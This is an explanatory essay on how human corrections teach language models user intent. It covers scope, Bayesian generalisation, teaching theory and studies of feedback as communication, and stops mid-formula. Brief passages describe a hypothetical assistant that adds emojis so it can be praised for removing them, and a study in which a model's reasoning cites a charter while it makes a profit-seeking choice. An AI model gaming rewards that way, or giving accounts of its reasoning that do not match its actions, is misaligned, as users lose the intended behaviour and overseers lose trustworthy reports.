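# What a few human corrections can and cannot teach an AI model about intent

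## What a correction is and what it could teach

Large language models learn from huge amounts of text and write replies to people's requests. People who use them for emails, code or planning regularly have to correct them. A correction is any signal from a person that an output was wrong or should be different. The person usually wants the model to fix that output and to get the next case right without another correction.

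*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky et al., 2024), a paper on adapting models to plain-language feedback, uses the example of a user who tells a model not to use emojis when drafting emails to the boss. Suppose the user writes this after reading a draft that ends in a smiling face. At the least, the model could learn to remove the emoji from this email. It could also learn the rule that emails to the boss contain no emojis, whatever they are about. Behind the rule is a goal the user doesn't state, which is probably to look professional to superiors.

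The user's intent consists of the rule, the cases it covers and the goal it serves. A model that learned only the fix would still put a smiling face in tomorrow's email to the boss. A model that learned the rule would leave it out of that email but might still send a winking face to the boss's own manager. A model that learned the goal would leave out the winking face too, and would probably avoid "lol" as well.

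### Verdicts, edits and rules

Corrections come in three main kinds. A verdict, such as a thumbs-down or a reply of "no, that's wrong", marks the output as bad. An edited version replaces the output with what the person wanted, which here is the same email without the face emoji. A stated rule puts the change into words, as the emoji sentence does.

Kinds of correction differ in how much information they carry. *Let Me Teach You* (2023), which applies research on teaching to language models, calls this the "load" of feedback, which ranges from a single correct/incorrect bit to the right answer with an explanation. A bare verdict, at the low end, is evaluative feedback, which rates the output but leaves open what to do instead. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes feedback that shows how to improve as instructive, and notes that giving it takes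 effort because the person has to imagine a better output and then demonstrate or describe it.

An edit establishes only a local preference, though it looks more informative. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses "correction" in a narrower sense, for a change Δξ to a piece of behaviour ξ such that ξ + Δξ > ξ, meaning that the person prefers the changed behaviour to the original. The behaviour can be a robot's path or equally an email. For an email, the inequality compares two versions of that one email, and it holds whether the face emoji was wrong because of the boss, because of the topic or because the user no longer likes emojis at all.

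The same gap appears when software describes an edit in words. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes a system in which a model summarises each edit together with its context. In its sample note, the user changed "Best regards," to "Thanks," in an email to Jack about available dates. The note is accurate, but it doesn't show whether the user wants "Thanks" for Jack, for every scheduling email or for everyone.

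The emoji sentence is a favourable case because it states its rule explicitly. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports that in 300 hand-labelled real conversations, users mostly repeated or rephrased their request, or asked for clarification. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that people seldom state how they want an assistant to behave, and instead show it in reactions scattered over unrelated sessions.

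### Three routes into a model

A correction can reach a model through the conversation, through a stored memory or through further training.

A correction made in a conversation becomes part of the text the model reads before writing its next reply. Adapting to examples or instructions in that text is called in-context learning. It does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. The correction is therefore lost when the chat ends unless something saves it.

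A memory system saves a correction by storing a note and adding it to later prompts. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, the model writes such notes from the user's corrections, and the program loads them at the start of every session. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes the notes as context, not enforced settings, so the model can fail to follow them. Users can also write rules by hand, including rules that load only when the model works with certain files. ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 with notes that it saved mostly when users explicitly asked it to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains how a background process, introduced in 2025 and rebuilt in 2026, now extracts preferences from past chats without such a request.

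Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights. It has three common forms:

- Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a prompt with a target reply and adjusts the weights to make that reply more probable. For the emoji correction, the prompt would be the request for the email and the target would be the user's edited version. Nothing in the target marks which of its words mattered.
- Training on pairs uses two replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method, raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, taking the model before training as the baseline. An edit supplies such a pair at no extra cost, since the draft is the rejected reply and the user's version the preferred one.
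- In reinforcement learning the model writes replies, receives a score for each and shifts towards whatever scores well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets it out, the score comes from a reward model, a second model that has learned from human comparisons to predict which replies people like.

The methods overlap in practice. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF and the DPO family as branches of preference fine-tuning. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) uses the same edits as supervision, preferences and reward.

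What a correction can teach depends partly on how much of it reaches the model in training. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), ranks training methods by how much they compress language. One of its examples is the judgement that response A is better than response B because A addresses an edge case. Preference training reduces this to a pair, with A preferred to B, and drops the reason. The emoji rule would lose its qualifier in the same way. If every training prompt is an email to the boss, the words "to my boss" make no difference to the data, and a model could fit the data perfectly by never using emojis anywhere.

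The routes also differ in reach: a correction in a chat affects that chat, a memory affects one person's later sessions, and fine-tuning affects everyone who uses the resulting model. Any of these may be broader or narrower than the corrector intended. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) describes a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan. The objection is right for that user but a poor lesson for a model that serves everybody. The researchers had a model classify corrections from real chats by whether they held for all future users who asked the same question, and 47.9% did. A human checker agreed with 86.1% of a sample of those decisions, so the share is approximate.

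### Scope and its two errors

The scope of a correction is the set of situations in which the corrector wants the change to apply. Stephan and colleagues sort requests into three groups around it, and the emoji rule fills them easily:

- In-scope requests are those where the change should apply, such as an email asking the boss to move Thursday's meeting.
- Near-scope requests resemble the correction in wording or topic but lie outside it. An email to a friend that complains about the boss would be one.
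- Out-of-scope requests have nothing to do with the correction, such as a question about when the Haitian revolution began.

Overgeneralisation means applying a correction outside its scope, as when the model strips the emojis from the email to the friend. Undergeneralisation means failing to apply it everywhere within its scope. If the user gave the correction on a meeting request, the model might leave emojis out of later meeting requests but still put them in a thank-you note to the boss.

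The scope of a correction can depend on more than who receives an email. Li and colleagues index each preference by user, context, aspect of behaviour and time. They based four simulated users on television characters and compared each one's preferences at work and in private life. The preferences differed in 18 of 56 cases. Time matters because people change their minds or get a new boss who writes informally.

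A useful test has to check for both overgeneralising and undergeneralising, because a model can avoid the first by ignoring every correction and the second by applying every correction everywhere. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests how assistants use remembered preferences, has one scoring field for excessive use and another for discarding a preference that would still have helped. Its graders count a preference as misused only if it controls a part of the decision outside its scope, not if the assistant merely mentions it.

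Current models strongly tend to overgeneralise preferences stored in their memory. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) gave eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, a remembered preference and the same request in two situations, only one of which called for the preference. The models applied it in both situations in 71.0% to 92.0% of the scored pairs. In one case, the user drinks only hand-poured coffee but has just enough credit left for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the urn coffee when choosing among prepared answers, but when it wrote its own answer, it advised the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later.

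### Few is not the same as narrow

Corrections are few when there are a small number of them, and narrow when they are all of one kind, however many there are. Three edited emails to the boss are both few and narrow. Corrections to one email, one slide deck and one cover letter are just as few but far more varied, while five thousand edited emails to the boss are many but still narrow.

Having too few examples and having too little variety among them are problems with different solutions. More corrected emails to the boss make a model more certain that emojis don't belong in emails to the boss, but only a different kind of example can teach it about emails to friends, clients or directors. An experiment with thousands of uniform examples is therefore weak evidence about what three corrections would do, and vice versa.

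In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) wanted a small model, Qwen3-4B, to box all its final answers, but they fine-tuned it only on maths questions with boxed answers. On questions outside maths, the model boxed only 10.3% of its answers. They count this as undergeneralisation, though from the training data alone it would be reasonable to infer that boxes are a maths convention. When they began each training answer with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%. The sentence's meaning cannot fully explain the rise, because a filler sentence that never mentions boxes brought the rate to 62.5%, a result they could not explain.

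Narrow data can also have effects far from the task. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports on fine-tuning different checkpoints, which are saved stages of a model's original training, on insecure code. The same code made some checkpoints more likely to make harmful choices on unrelated questions and others slightly safer. So narrow training sometimes affects behavior outside its task, in a direction that depends on the model. Neither comparison varied the number of examples, so neither shows how the outcome would change with fewer.

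"Few" is ambiguous because the person's corrections and the training examples are counted separately. Stephan and colleagues start from one sentence of feedback and have a model expand it into hundreds of training prompts. The fine-tuning therefore runs on a large dataset, most of which reflects another model's prediction of what the user meant.

### What would count as having learned the intent

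Repairing the output at hand is the weakest evidence that a model has learned from a correction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise faulty replies from real chats, with and without the user's feedback. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the user's complaint in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B did so in 53% and 26%. These figures are rough, since the automatic grader agreed only weakly with human annotators on real chats, but they do show that corrections carry information the models lacked. However, the test only covers revising a single reply, so a model could score perfectly and still repeat the fault in its next one.

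Better evidence comes from new cases, on both sides of the boundary of the scope. The most telling are those where the surface rule and the goal come apart. If the user's goal is to look professional to superiors, the emoji correction has cases like these:

| New request | Following the rule to the letter | Serving the goal |
|---|---|---|
| A thank-you note to the boss | No emojis | No emojis |
| A birthday email to a friend | Emojis are fine | Emojis are fine |
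| A first email to a director two levels up | Emojis are fine | No emojis |
| A list of emojis for the team chat, which the boss has asked for by email | No emojis | Emojis are needed |

A model that had learned only the rule and one that had learned the goal would both pass the thank-you note and birthday email cases. Only the cases with the director and the emoji list would show which of the two a model had learned.

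Grading has to check whether the revision fixed the specific fault. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected cases from real chats where the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the revision made without it had not. They then asked a strong model which reply was better overall. It chose the fixed reply in only 34% of cases when Gemini had written the revisions and 54% when Qwen had, so a general preference score would have hidden much of what the corrections achieved.

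A model's own account of the intent is also poor evidence that it has learned that intent. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) trains models on demonstrations that fit two motives, following a written charter or seeking profit, and then tests which motive the models have picked up. One model had been exposed to the charter in an earlier stage of training. Its written reasoning often went through the charter's concepts, sometimes repeating phrases word for word, but the model then made the profit-seeking choice.

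## Why a few corrections fit many intentions

The charter experiment used demonstrations that fit two motives by design. Everyday corrections fit far more than two intentions without anyone planning it. The argument for this has three steps:

1. Any finite set of corrections fits many different rules.
2. The corrections alone do not choose among the rules that fit.
3. The choice therefore depends on the learner's prior, meaning what it favours before it sees the evidence, and on its assumptions about how the corrections came about.

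Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. Learning remains possible, but two learners can receive the same three corrections, reason without error and still treat the fourth email differently.

### Many rules fit the same corrections

A user who likes reading about tennis might follow the professional circuit or want to improve their own serve. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and adds that a few tennis articles might not show whether the user would also enjoy satire about tennis.

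Suppose there are 200 situations in which a model might use an emoji, and a rule marks each one as fine or wrong. There are then 2^200 possible rules. Each verdict from the user settles one situation and halves the number of rules that still fit, so three verdicts leave 2^197. For any situation the user hasn't judged, exactly half of the remaining rules allow the emoji and half forbid it. If all those rules counted equally, the three verdicts would not help the model judge a fourth situation.

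Almost all of these rules are absurd. One forbids emojis in three particular emails to the boss and in messages to the dentist. It fits the corrections as well as any other rule does, so a learner needs a prior to reject it. Several sensible rules also fit. The narrowest bans emojis in emails to the boss, and the broadest bans them everywhere.

A stated rule removes much of this ambiguity, but not all of it. "No emojis in emails to my boss" leaves open whether it covers an email to a client that copies the boss.

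Adding more examples of the same kind doesn't show which intention is meant either. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) describes an image classifier that should recognise birds but relies on the water behind them. If most of the birds in the training images are on water, the labels largely fit both "bird" and "water background", however many images there are. In the paper's studies, 26 non-experts looked at a classifier's errors and typed short descriptions of what caused them. Retraining with those descriptions raised accuracy by an average of 17.1% on the groups of images it had classified least accurately.

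### How evidence can favour a narrower rule

The claim that corrections don't choose among the rules that fit may look too strong. If a user's first three complaints about emojis all concern emails to the boss, most people would suspect that the boss matters. Bayes' rule shows where that suspicion comes from:

P(h | x) = P(x | h) × P(h) / Σ P(x | h′) × P(h′)

Here h is a candidate rule and x is a correction. P(h) is the prior probability of the rule. P(x | h), the likelihood, is how probable this correction would be if h were the user's rule. The denominator adds up the product of these two for every candidate, so that the posterior probabilities total 1. A rule that doesn't fit the correction has a likelihood of 0, so its posterior probability is also 0. A correction changes the odds between two rules that do fit only if their likelihoods differ.

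They do differ if each correction is a random draw from the situations the rule covers. A rule that covers |h| situations then gives each one the probability

P(x | h) = 1/|h|

According to the size principle, the fewer situations a rule covers, the more strongly it predicts each of them. The likelihood of n independent corrections under a rule h is 1/|h|^n, where |h| is the number of situations the rule covers. A smaller rule's advantage therefore grows exponentially with n, as Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) explain in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*.

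Suppose three rules start out equally likely and cover 10, 40 and 200 situations. One correction in an email to the boss has a likelihood of 0.1 under the first rule, 0.025 under the second and 0.005 under the third. These add up to 0.13, and dividing each by 0.13 gives the rules' posterior probabilities. For three corrections, each likelihood is cubed and then divided by the sum of the cubes.

| Rule | Situations covered | After one correction | After three corrections |
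|---|---|---|---|
| No emojis in emails to the boss | 10 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| No emojis in work emails | 40 | 0.19 | 0.015 |
| No emojis in any message | 200 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |

The learner decides about a new case by adding up the posterior probabilities of the rules that cover it. An email to a colleague falls under the two wider rules, so the probability that an emoji would be wrong there is about 0.23 after one correction and under 0.02 after three.

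The learner's prior still matters. One correction favours the boss rule over the ban on all emojis by 20 to 1, so a learner that began by thinking the total ban 20 times as likely would consider the two equally likely after that correction. After three corrections the ratio is 8,000 to 1, which only a prior that very strongly favoured the total ban could offset.

A learner also needs a prior to avoid rules that are too small. Suppose a fourth candidate covers only the three emails that the user corrected and has the same prior probability as the others. Its likelihood is (1/3)³, which makes it 37 times as probable as the boss rule. The size principle alone therefore favours memorising the corrections. To prefer the boss rule, the learner must give arbitrary lists of emails a much lower prior probability.

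The Bayesian model in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) has an adjustable prior of this kind. The model infers a rule from a few example numbers, and a single setting divides the prior probability between mathematical rules, such as "even numbers", and ranges, such as "20 to 30". Changing the setting changes what the model infers from the same examples.

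### How the corrections came about

The figures in the table depend on the user's corrections being a random sample of the cases the rule covers. Suppose instead that the user reads drafts to the boss carefully and sends everything else unread. All the corrections will then be in emails to the boss, whatever the user's rule is. The corrections are equally likely under all three rules, so each posterior stays at one third however many corrections the user makes.

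Navarro, Dry and Lee call these two assumptions strong and weak sampling in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*. They argue that the truth usually lies in between, because real observations often come in related clusters. In one of their examples, a drinker's first four beers are all Australian, two are the same brand, and all contain 4.5% or 4.6% alcohol. If the drinker treated them as four independent draws, a Belgian beer at 8.5% would be a great surprise. Three corrections in one email thread are similarly related, so they are weaker evidence than three independent corrections.

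Their formula for the middle ground is

P(x | h) = (1 − θ)/|X| + θ/|h|

where |X| is the total number of possible situations and θ is the probability that any one observation is strongly sampled. With θ at 0.1 and 200 situations in all, three corrections give the emoji rules posteriors of about 0.87, 0.10 and 0.04. So a learner doesn't have to trust the sampling much for repeated corrections to point towards the narrow rule, but it does have to trust it a little.

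People's use of the size principle also depends on how they think the examples were chosen. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) found that people followed it more often when he made strong sampling explicit, but even then not consistently. An example that someone picks to teach with can reveal more than one drawn at random.

A contrasting case avoids most of this uncertainty. Suppose the user reads an email to a colleague, sees an emoji in it and approves the email. Both wider rules forbid that emoji, so their likelihoods fall to 0 and only the boss rule remains, under either sampling assumption. The user must have read the draft, because sending it unread is not evidence of what they want. Even a real approval does not test rules that don't cover this colleague, such as "no emojis to anyone senior".

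A list of corrections is therefore incomplete evidence. A learner would also need to know which drafts the user read and left alone.

### Why emoji corrections can't reveal a wish for formality

Suppose the user really wants emails to the boss to be formal. A formal email has no emojis, so "be formal with the boss" and "no emojis to the boss" both forbid emojis in emails to the boss and allow them in emails to colleagues. However many emojis the user corrects or approves, the model can't tell from those judgments which of the two the user means.

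A single correction of another kind would help distinguish the two rules. If the user deletes "lol" from an email to the boss, the formality rule explains the deletion, but the emoji rule doesn't.

The size principle favors a rule against emojis over a rule requiring formality only if the drafts contained other informal language, such as slang, that the user saw and let stand. Formality covers more faults than emojis do, so a user who wanted it would probably have corrected some of the slang too. The evidence for the narrower rule would then come from the slang the user accepted. If emojis were the only informal thing in the drafts, the user never had a chance to show a wider preference, and the odds between the two rules stay where the prior put them.

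### How much a verdict can carry

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, however good the learner is. Ten verdicts have 1,024 possible combinations, so they can distinguish at most 1,024 rules. They often distinguish fewer, because a verdict the learner could have predicted carries less than one bit. This limit doesn't apply to edits and stated rules, which can carry more.

The limit is quite severe for ordinary rules. Suppose 20 yes-or-no features describe a message, such as whether it is an email, whether it goes to the boss and whether it is about a meeting. Each rule forbids emojis whenever a particular set of these features is present. There are 2^20 such rules, or just over a million, and a learner would need at least 20 verdicts to be sure of identifying the right one.

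This bound assumes that nobody who knows the rule chose the cases. A teacher who knows the rule can do much better, because both the choice of case and the verdict carry information. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) use the teaching dimension to measure how few examples such a teacher needs. They define a concept as a division of all cases into positive and negative. A teaching sequence for a concept is a list of labelled examples that fits that concept and no other concept in the set under consideration. The teaching dimension of the set is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for the concept that needs the most examples.

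For rules like the ones about messages, a teacher needs r + 1 examples to teach a rule with r conditions, or r examples if the rule uses every feature. For instance, the rule that emojis are wrong in emails to the boss has two conditions, so three examples are enough to distinguish it from more than a million other rules. The teacher first shows an email to the boss with every other feature absent and marks the emoji as wrong. This proves that no other feature is necessary. The teacher then removes one condition at a time, showing an email to somebody else and a chat message to the boss, and marks the emoji as fine in both.

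Only one of those three examples is a correction. The other two show where an emoji is acceptable, and a user who comments only on mistakes will never supply them.

Some sets of concepts are much easier to teach and others much harder. Goldman and Kearns construct a set in which each concept has a case that only it marks as positive, so a single example identifies it. At the other extreme is a set containing a total ban on emojis in 200 situations and 200 rival rules, each of which allows emojis in a different one of those situations. One example is enough to teach any of the rival rules, but teaching the total ban takes 200, because each example eliminates only one rival.

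These results hold for any learner that keeps to the evidence, whatever its prior. A learner that assumes there are no exceptions until it sees one would need far fewer examples, but it would be wrong whenever the user had an exception in mind but hadn't mentioned it.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

People sometimes make mistakes in their corrections, although we have so far treated each correction as a reliable sign of what the user wants. If a user changes "Thursday" to "Tuesday" in a draft about a meeting, the AI model can't tell from the edit alone whether the user wants to meet on Tuesday or misread the calendar.

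Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observing a person's behaviour is not enough to determine what the person wants. They study inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a person's goals from their actions. In their model, a reward function R represents what the person wants, and a planner p turns those wants into behaviour π, including any biases and errors. The observer sees π and looks for a planner and reward function such that p(R) = π. Any reward function can fit any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores R and produces π. The proof assumes the observer already knows exactly how the person would act in every situation, so further corrections wouldn't help.

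The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Several useless explanations of a person's behaviour then come out close to the simplest possible:

- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person's only wish is to do exactly what they do, and they always succeed.
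- The person wants to do anything else, and always picks the option they like least.

A short program can build each of these explanations from a description of the behaviour. Any other explanation must also be able to produce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. Reversing a sensible explanation also adds little to its length. For example, if a person's emoji deletions fit wanting to look professional and being good at it, they also fit wanting to look unprofessional and being equally bad at it.

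The other half of the argument is weaker. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account of a person's goals and biases is considerably more complex than these useless ones, mainly because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large each mistake was. That shows the sensible account is complex, but not that a shorter description of the behaviour exists. A person's goals and biases produced the behaviour, so an account of them might be the most compact description. Even then, simplicity would hardly separate it from its reversed version, which needs only a few extra symbols.

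### Shared knowledge of people as a prior

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone cannot supply them.

A language model may already have absorbed many such assumptions from human writing, for example that people want to make a good impression on their boss, that some managers find a smiling face too casual, and that people misread calendars. A model with this background would give almost no weight to the possibility that the user is trying to look unprofessional. The best reply to the underdetermination argument is to accept all three steps and argue that such a prior is good enough.

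The assumptions can be short. The post *normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a hypothetical short procedure that searches an agent's program for a part that scores outcomes and a part that uses those scores to choose actions. If it finds both, it can extract a reward function far more complex than itself. It would not find such parts in a human brain, so a version for people would need more knowledge of how they work. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that an AI which understands human concepts might need little more than an instruction to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. A commenter asked whether this would lead to the right assumptions, and the reply was that it would not, but that it would come closer than other approaches.

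The reply assumes that the model uses its knowledge when it is corrected, but a model can have knowledge without using it. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that language models favoured the smaller of two fitting categories only when the prompt led them to consider the candidates. A lack of relevant facts didn't explain why the models otherwise failed to do this.

Inferring intent from a few corrections also relies on the user resembling the people the model has read about. Judgements about other people's motives vary more than everyday agreement suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite work in which people disagreed about which of two choices was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

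Finally, the AI model's picture of people has to be accurate enough to interpret their corrections. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider it unrealistic to remove all ambiguity, or all error in the assumed link between what people want and what they do, except perhaps in very narrow domains. They cite experiments in which a wrong model of the person led to large errors in the inferred goals, and a better model led to smaller ones. A prior drawn from people in general will work well for a user with common tastes, but when a user's tastes are unusual, it will bias the interpretation of each correction towards what most people would have meant.

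## How people read a correction as a message from a teacher

A correction fits as many possible intentions when a person receives it as when an AI model does. A boss who frowns at a smiling face in an email might dislike emojis, that particular joke or the whole tone. Yet people often work out what the other person wants. One explanation is that they treat the correction as a message from someone who knows the answer and is trying to communicate it.

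### Two ways to learn from praise and blame

Psychologists long assumed that people respond to praise and blame as a rat responds to food, by doing more of whatever brought the reward. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compares this account with another, in which praise and blame communicate to the learner what the teacher wants, and describes a model learner for each.

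The first learner treats feedback as a quantity to maximise. It gives every action a value:

Q(s, a) = f + max E[γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …]

Here s is the situation, a is the action and f is the teacher's immediate feedback, positive for a reward and negative for a punishment. The terms f₁, f₂ and so on are the feedback on later actions, and E means the expected, or average, value. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later feedback counts. "Max" means the learner plans to follow the course of action that brings the highest total feedback. In each situation it takes the action with the highest value.

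The second learner treats feedback as evidence. It considers many possible target policies, each of which names the right action for every situation, and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the numbers now count the actions so far. P(π*) is the prior, and each of the other factors is the likelihood of one piece of feedback if π* were the teacher's target policy. Suppose the learner expects praise after 90% of right actions and 10% of wrong ones. One "good dog" then multiplies the odds of the policies that recommend the action, relative to those that don't, by nine. To choose an action, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the policies that recommend each one and takes the action with the highest total.

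If there is only one action to teach, such as pressing a lever, the two learners behave alike. They can differ when one action leads to another.

### How praise for every right step creates a loop

Ho and colleagues use the example of a dog whose owner wants it to walk along a path into the house and stay out of the garden. In their experiments, the yard is a grid of nine tiles. The dog starts in the bottom left corner, and the path runs up the left side and along the top to the house in the top right corner. The other four tiles are garden, so the right route is up, up, right, right.

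Suppose the owner gives +1 for every right step and −1 for every wrong one. Leaving the garden is right, so that earns +1 as well. The dog can now walk in a circle:

| Move | Where it leads | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Along the path | +1 |
| Up | Along the path | +1 |
| Right | Along the path | +1 |
| Down | Into the garden | −1 |
| Down | Further through the garden | −1 |
| Left | Out of the garden, back to the start | +1 |

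The dog is back where it began and has gained 2. Going straight home would earn 4 and end the day. If a day lasts ten steps, a dog that maximises rewards would walk the circle once and then go home, for a total of 6. With no limit on steps and little discounting, it would never go home.

A dog that reads the same six signals as messages learns that the two downward moves were wrong, so it has no reason to walk the circle again. On its next trip, when it reaches the top of the garden, it will take the only other way forward, which leads into the house.

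The owner could remove the loop by giving smaller rewards along the path or by punishing each downward move by more than 2. A teacher who thinks of feedback as an incentive should make one of these changes once the dog starts circling. Whether people leave such loops in their feedback therefore suggests what kind of learner they have in mind.

### What people did when they taught

In the first set of experiments, Ho and colleagues showed 40 people 24 dogs, each making a single move. The participants responded on a scale from a mild electric shock to treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. Of the 39 people whose data were usable, 36 gave feedback that contained at least one profitable loop, even after the researchers accounted for how each person thought a dog would weigh scolding against praise. The circle in the table earned an average of 1.20. A second experiment limited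 40 people to physical feedback and another 40 to verbal feedback. Loops appeared in the responses of 36 people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group.

In the first experiment, 15 people mostly rewarded right moves and punished wrong ones, but 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction. Neither account had predicted this second pattern, which may be a way to teach "stay on the path" before the rest of the task.

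The second set tested whether people remove the loops as a learner improves. Participants trained one dog, not knowing that it improved on a fixed schedule whatever they did. After eight days, the circle still earned an average of 0.67 from 37 people. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog did the task perfectly for seven days before it walked the circle, and the average fell to 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. This is the weakest evidence for the message account, because rewards that shrink as the learner improves would also make sense as incentives. However, people still gave about 0.43 for each right step along the path, and a teacher concerned about incentives could have made the circle unprofitable much sooner.

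In the third set, the learners responded to feedback. Three experiments, each with 180 people, used six learning algorithms. Four maximised rewards, and two treated feedback as a message and inferred the teacher's target from it. The learner looked like a dog in two experiments and a four-year-old boy in the third, where he had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. Over ten simulated days, people could teach both kinds of learner to keep to the path, but they were much better at teaching the whole task to the learners that inferred the target. The maximising learners tended to stay on the path collecting praise instead of finishing the task.

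The teachers did not adapt to this, and gave the maximisers no less praise for the early steps than they gave the other learners. In the first of the three experiments, they even gave slightly more to the algorithms that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting the loops. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, since participants' ratings of the dog's ability in the eight-day experiment had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. People can apparently see that a learner is doing badly without realising that it has misunderstood what their praise is for.

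These results make it unlikely that people use feedback purely as an incentive, but people may still use it partly as one. Also, the learners were virtual, and the researchers designed the task so that sensible signals would create loops.

The loop matters for AI models trained with reinforcement learning. A model that writes one reply and receives one score resembles the lever case, where the two accounts agree, but the accounts can differ when people score the steps of a longer task. If a user praised an assistant every time it removed an emoji, an assistant that maximised praise could add an emoji to each draft just to remove it. A learner can avoid such loops by considering only immediate rewards, but Ho and colleagues point out that this also prevents it from generalising usefully to later actions.

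### Why the lesson can outlast the praise

Some ordinary learning is hard to explain if people only pursue rewards. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, describe a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. The student keeps writing that way after he graduates and the mentor stops reading his work. A learner that only maximised praise would eventually stop. But if the student took the praise as information about good writing, he has reason to continue, because the information is still true after the praise ends. A person who corrects a model usually wants the change to last after the corrections stop, too.

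What people infer from praise or criticism depends on what they think the teacher knows about them. Ho and colleagues cite research in which people who believed a teacher didn't know their ability took praise as a good sign and criticism as a bad one. When they believed the teacher did know it, the pattern reversed. Praise for an easy task can suggest that the teacher expected little.

Punishment can also work as a message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that carries a clear message to be as effective as a harmful one. A conference summary, *Punishment*, reports that people sometimes preferred the harmless kind and expected learning to depend on how easily the punished person could infer the message. Both findings concern what people expect punishment to do, so they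 are weaker evidence about how much anyone learns from it. MIT's *Learning from punishment* describes research in which participants read about an authority punishing someone in an imaginary society. Their conclusions depended on what they already believed about the authority and about how wrong the act was.

### Children look for the aim behind an action

Very young children can infer an aim they have never seen anyone achieve. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested forty 18-month-olds in four groups of ten, using five objects he had built so that the children could not have seen them before. One was a small dumbbell that came apart if someone pulled it hard. One group watched an adult pull it apart. Another watched the adult try three times, but a hand slipped off the end each time. The adult didn't talk about the task or look disappointed. Two control groups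 saw neither the complete action nor the attempts.

The children who had seen only failed attempts completed the actions the adult had been trying to perform, instead of copying the slips of the adult's hands. In a second experiment, a mechanical device traced the same movements as the adult's hands, and the children who watched it did not produce the intended actions. Children seem to have looked for a purpose only when a person was acting.

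*The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children* discusses the objection that this task may measure whether children understand desires, not intentions. The distinction is important for theories of child development but less so for corrections, because either way the child infers the adult's goal from behaviour that failed to achieve it.

People also signal when they are teaching. According to Csibra and Gergely's theory of natural pedagogy, infants treat cues such as eye contact and their own name as signs that an adult is addressing them. They then expect to learn something that applies beyond the present moment. A user who begins a correction with "for future reference" gives a model a similar cue.

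Infants seem to expect communication to carry intentions from one person to another. Cheung, Xiao and Lai (2012), in *Twelve-Month-Olds' Understanding of Intention Transfer through Communication*, had infants watch one woman speak, clap, read aloud or stay silent before a second woman picked up one of two objects. Later the first woman reached for an object herself. The infants looked longer, a sign of surprise, if she took the object the second woman had not picked up, but only if she had earlier spoken or clapped. They apparently took speaking and clapping as communication, but not reading aloud.

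Natural pedagogy doesn't seem to depend on schools. Some recordings in *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* show children of two and three using it with infants. According to research that Ho and colleagues cite, dogs also respond to eye contact and similar cues, but wolves don't.

### When a teacher chooses the examples

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) study how people learn from examples that a helpful teacher chose, which researchers call pedagogical sampling. The teacher picks examples that will lead the learner to the right idea, and the learner interprets them on that assumption. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, set out the reasoning as two steps that can repeat:

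- learner: P(r | d) ∝ P(d | r)
- teacher: P(d | r) ∝ P(r | d)

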